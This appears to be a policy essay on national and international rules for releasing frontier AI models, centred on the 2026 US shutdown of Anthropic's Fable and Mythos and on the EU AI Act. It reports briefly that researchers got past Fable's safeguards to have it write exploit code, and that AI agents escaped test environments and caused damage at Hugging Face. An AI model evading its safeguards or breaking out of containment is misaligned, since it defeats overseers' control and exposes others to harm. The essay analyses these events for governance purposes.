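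Large training runs are difficult to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Trager and colleagues suggest registering those chips and giving regulators the technical means to check that a declared project ran on the declared hardware. Breaches of a rule against publishing weights would be even easier to detect, since anyone can download the model and test it. Nobody could reliably detect a small group fine-tuning a downloaded model, so a standard has to prevent dangerous weights from becoming public.

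An inspector who learns how a leading model works could pass the secret to a rival. Trager and colleagues would let national regulators inspect their own countries' companies and share only what the international body needs to certify each country. This protects secrets but makes it easier for regulators to favour domestic companies. Importing countries could run their own checks, as the United States does in aviation, but a government could use these as an excuse to keep out foreign competitors.

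Even honest governments may enforce outdated rules. Özcan and colleagues think formal international standards take too long to keep up with AI, so they propose that government AI safety institutes develop thresholds and test methods in the meantime. Countries could also write a treaty with lasting duties, such as testing before release and reporting accidents, and let a technical body change the tests every few months. That body would need clear limits on its powers, because a small change to a threshold could ban a company's main product.

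Industry already influences the proposals. Two of Trager's co-authors worked at Microsoft, Ho's co-authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Z.ai employees helped to write the open-weight framework. Companies know their models better than anyone else does, so tests designed without them would probably be worse. But they may favour thresholds that their own models pass.

The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood, gives environmental, social and economic interests equal voting power in its general assembly. An AI standards body could limit developers' influence by dividing votes in a similar way among companies, independent scientists and representatives of the public. Developers could propose tests, while people who don't profit from releases set the thresholds.

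## Release rules that governments have tried

No international body of that kind exists, so governments have written release rules separately. None of these rules delays wide deployment until several countries share a standard. Some depend on the developer's consent, and others let a company release a model without anyone's approval.

| Rule | Models covered | Does it act before release? | Does it bind? | Open weights |
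|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Models above a classified level of cyber ability | Yes, for up to 30 days | No | Not mentioned |
| US export directive, June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No, it came three days after | Yes, until its withdrawal | Probably out of reach once published |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable | Partly, but no approval is needed | Yes | Less paperwork, except for the most capable |
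| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Services offered to the public in China | Yes, if the service could influence public opinion | Yes | Aimed at services rather than published files |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Models from the companies that signed | Outside testing "where appropriate" | No | No common limit |

### The American order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government.

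All of this is voluntary. The order bars its use to create a mandatory licence for developing or publishing models. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the president would legally have needed authority from Congress to create one this way. A rejected draft from May would have allowed the government up to 90 days of access, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

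The order resembles a release gate in that experts test a model before the public gets it. But the threshold is secret, and a developer whose model does badly on the tests can release it anyway. The tests also cover only cyber capabilities, so a model poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would not qualify for review.

The text doesn't mention open weights. An American developer could volunteer an open model for review before publishing it, but Z.ai has little reason to send its models to the NSA.

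### The shutdown of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners on 9 June, a week after the order. It had told the government about the planned release several times without hearing an objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials had made clear this release would be the first test of the order.

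On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. At least five other companies called the administration. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so its warning is harder to dismiss as a rival's attack.

Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, but did not describe the threat. David Sacks wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused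 to fix anything.

The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and people living in the United States who were neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents. Because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, it shut down both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

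### The dispute over the reasons

In the directive, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In public, officials talked mainly about the bypass. Semafor reported that they suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic said nobody had raised this suspicion with the company.

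In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, known flaws. It later tested other models on the same material and reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

If those results are right, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic was defending its own product, but others agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions a normal defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

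Officials might reasonably have feared that a bypass that unlocked ordinary security work would soon unlock something worse. That fear would have justified urgent testing and perhaps a short suspension. But the administration never published evidence that the bypass gave access to the abilities that set Mythos apart, so outsiders have little reason to prefer its account of the technical facts.

The directive was also poorly suited to stopping a bypass. An American criminal could use the same prompts as a foreign one, but the order did not restrict Americans. It kept American criminals out only because Anthropic had to shut out everyone.

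### How access came back

On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed offline. Restoring Mythos first made some sense, even though it had fewer safeguards, because its users were vetted.

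Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless coding work. According to Anthropic, government testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

Lutnick's letter listed three commitments from Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter contained no criteria for reimposing them and no right to a hearing or an appeal. The law firm represented a customer that sued over the shutdown, but what it says is missing is easy to check against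 the letter's terms.

In September, Lutnick said the administration trusted Anthropic again because "They've done what we asked" (Axios' *Lutnick* (2026)). Anthropic had to satisfy an official, without a published standard it could use to show that it had complied.

### Is using a model an export?

American export law covers giving controlled technology to a foreigner, even inside the United States. But someone who uses Fable never receives its weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had found in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought Commerce lacked it.

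The Commerce Department could argue that giving someone access to a model amounts to exporting it, because of the risk of distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this doubtful. The rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the country don't cover the machine-readable version of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

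No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

Export rules also exempt software that is already widely available. Anthropic might have relied on that exemption for Fable, but it fits open weights far better. The government may therefore have found a way to stop a service that the developer could correct or withdraw, but not a file that thousands of people have already downloaded. It could try to stop an American developer from publishing such a file, but it had no similar power over Z.ai.

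### Sudden restriction without a standard

The June shutdown supports one argument for hosted access, which is that access can be withdrawn quickly. Less than five hours after the directive arrived, nobody could use the models. If the bypass had let anyone carry out serious attacks, that speed would have been very valuable, and waiting for governments to negotiate a standard would have been foolish.

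But nobody outside the government knew what would trigger such an order. Officials told Axios that other models didn't reach the level of Mythos and that any future model at that level would have to go through the administration. Other developers couldn't test their models against this rough threshold. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) what standard Commerce had applied, whether it had tested other models against it, and who would decide when access could return.

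The order also took a tool away from defenders. Mythos partners in allied countries lost access along with everyone else, and Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals and researchers had been using Fable. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the shutdown a "wake-up call" about depending on other countries' technology. Foreign governments that agree have a reason to prefer models they can run themselves, including Chinese ones, so a restriction meant to keep a capability away from rivals could increase demand for open weights.

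Companies may also tell the government less if a report can lead to a shutdown within a day, as Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned after the directive.

An agreed way to measure a bypass would have helped. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which would score each bypass on four points:

- how far it takes users beyond what existing tools can do
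- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily people can find out about it

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first point. Anthropic proposed this scale after the dispute and stood to benefit from one that made its case look mild. Still, if both sides had accepted such a scale beforehand, they could have spent the afternoon of 12 June testing other models instead of arguing about whether Anthropic was taking the matter seriously.

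Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a legal process with clear rules. A law could allow an emergency suspension of a few days, after which the government would have to show its evidence to an independent reviewer or let the suspension lapse. This would let the government act quickly without keeping a model offline for 18 days on undisclosed grounds.

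### A voluntary framework that may work as a licence

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review process. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that they had finished on time but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies, as Nolan (2026) describes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

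In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that companies now need the government's permission to release models, although the process is officially voluntary under the order. The government has shown that it will shut down a model when a company resists. Two weeks after it did so, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. OpenAI launched it widely only after the administration approved in July.

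Conner's organisation often criticises Trump, but OpenAI's behaviour is good evidence for Conner's argument. OpenAI had customers waiting, so it is unlikely to have delayed a launch without a reason. But one launch right after a shutdown doesn't prove that every company will keep complying, and OpenAI may also have wanted a good relationship with a government that buys its products.

For the largest American companies, the arrangement probably works much like a licence, but it lacks the features that make licences tolerable, such as published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. Conner worries that an administration could favour companies in which the president's family has invested, or give one political party early access to a model before an election. He presents no evidence that either has happened, but secret rules would make such abuses hard to detect.

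The test questions should stay secret, but companies could still know the procedure, including how long a review takes and who makes the decision.

Secrecy also favours the companies that were invited to the briefing. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, smaller and open-source developers were largely left out, and more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. The White House still hadn't published it by 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that people didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The administration also declined to give key documents to the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, despite a September agreement that followed a lawsuit (The Information's *Trump Administration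 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

### Later changes in the United States

In the White House Accord of 29 September, the six companies also agreed to manage risk by monitoring their models during training and use, having an internal team check those controls, hiring an outside auditor and giving a board committee oversight of the results, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

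On 3 December, the companies and officials set deadlines of the end of 2026 for the companies to hire their auditors and 31 January 2027 for them to adopt minimum internal standards, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. These promises apply before release, which is an improvement on rules that apply only once a model has customers. But no company has to pass a common test before releasing a model. Monitoring also does little once other people run a model's open weights, and two signatories, Meta and Nvidia, publish such models.

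The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US government, has no permanent head and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*. The centre has since been renamed to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence". In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing some of its safety reports. The centre did publish an assessment of GLM-5.3 in September.

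Officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources*, 2026). Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress unwelcome findings, while others hope the centre will gain influence and money. The centre's results can support a global standard only if other countries believe that nobody edited them.

The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on 10 November, comes much closer to a release gate. Developers would have to give the NSA access to certain powerful models before release and again after major changes. The NSA would test for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and release would generally depend on the developer following its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the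 developer could release the model.

That deadline would protect companies from indefinite delay, but it would also let a dangerous model through if the NSA were short-staffed. The bill is still in committee, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. One of its sponsors, Josh Gottheimer, has also proposed keeping Chinese open-weight models off government devices, which could reduce the risk of hidden flaws in official systems.

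### The European Union's AI Act

The EU has the most developed binding rules. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues) contrasts the AI Act's mandatory duties and penalties with the American order, which has neither. The Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, these companies have had to document new models, give information to businesses that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

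The Act also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, ten times the limit that Trager and colleagues gave as an example. The European Commission can add a smaller model because of what it can do.

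These duties affect how a company prepares a release, but the company doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing. The company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the Commission can challenge that decision later. A voluntary code of practice adds detail, including a safety report to the Commission, but still leaves the release decision to the company.

Under the exemption for open-source models, a developer that publishes its weights under a free licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation for regulators or the information for other businesses. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk, and a licence with restrictions may not qualify. Z.ai might struggle to claim the exemption for GLM-5.3 because its licence requires some large hosting companies to pass a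 security review.

European law therefore doesn't exempt frontier developers from safety duties just because they release their models openly. But it doesn't set the stricter capability limit for open weights that Z.ai and Concordia AI's framework recommends. A developer that publishes weights has the same basic duty to reduce risk as one that offers hosted access, even though it has far fewer ways to do so after release.

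Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. That should deter a large company that sells in Europe, but it is less of a threat to a foreign developer that gives its weights away and has no European business.

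### Testing outside the market

The Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December over agents that got out of test environments, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. The investigations may test how far the Commission's powers reach before release, because some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover such testing.

Their argument is reasonable, because the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Lawmakers wanted scientists to experiment without filling in forms for every prototype. OpenAI never intended to sell the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so the company's tests of it look like the activity lawmakers meant to exclude.

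The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which could include what happened on Hugging Face's servers. But that exception seems designed for planned trials with the public, so it may not cover an accidental escape. The Commission has a stronger case where a released model took part, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, because the provider's duty to manage that model's risks continues when employees use it.

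If the lawyers are right, a company could avoid the Act's safety duties for its most dangerous model by never selling it. To close this gap without burdening ordinary research, lawmakers could require confinement and incident reports for any model above a capability threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it.

### China's support for open models

China also has binding rules, written mainly for services offered to the public. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, such a service can't launch in China without official clearance. Much of the assessment concerns forbidden content, including political content, so passing it is weak evidence of whether a model can write exploits. The measures don't cover research and development that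 a company doesn't offer to the public in China.

The Chinese government has meanwhile encouraged open models. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 supported open-source communities and sharing across borders. This policy is in China's national interest because American chip controls make it harder for Chinese companies to serve customers worldwide from their own data centres, and open weights let foreign businesses run the models on their own hardware.

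Official concern about AI safety in China has grown in 2026. On 3 November, the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for an AI system's whole life cycle, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival.

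It is unclear how Chinese leaders will reconcile these aims. A life-cycle standard could require developers to test models before publishing their weights, which would make something like Z.ai's two-week delay a legal requirement. Or it could focus on how companies run their services and not regulate publication. A testing requirement would matter far more to the rest of the world, because many of the strongest open models come from China.

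### Who has signed what

International agreements have attracted more support when they require less. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to support outside testing where appropriate and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk.

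The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign the Paris Call. Without the two main AI powers, it can't be a global standard, even if every signatory complies. It also lets a company decide that outside testing isn't appropriate for a particular model. The shared alerts are the most useful part, since a warning about an escaped agent or a serious bypass could help other developers within hours.

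A network of national AI institutes could supply the common tests. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. They have run joint tests to learn why different laboratories get different results from the same model, which is necessary work for any standard. China is not a member, and the network can't stop a release or make a developer hand over a model. If Chinese, British and Japanese testers ran the same private tests on GLM-5.3, they could compare results when they disagreed about its abilities instead of questioning each other's motives.

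The United Nations has much wider membership but little power over developers. In 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, neither of which can set binding rules. On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported.

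A year is very little time to negotiate a treaty. Governments at a UN conference in Geneva took 13 years to agree to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, and they haven't decided whether those rules will be binding. But a year is a long time in frontier AI, since Z.ai came close to Mythos Preview in less than five months. Guterres can't compel any country to take part, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade Washington and Beijing to negotiate.
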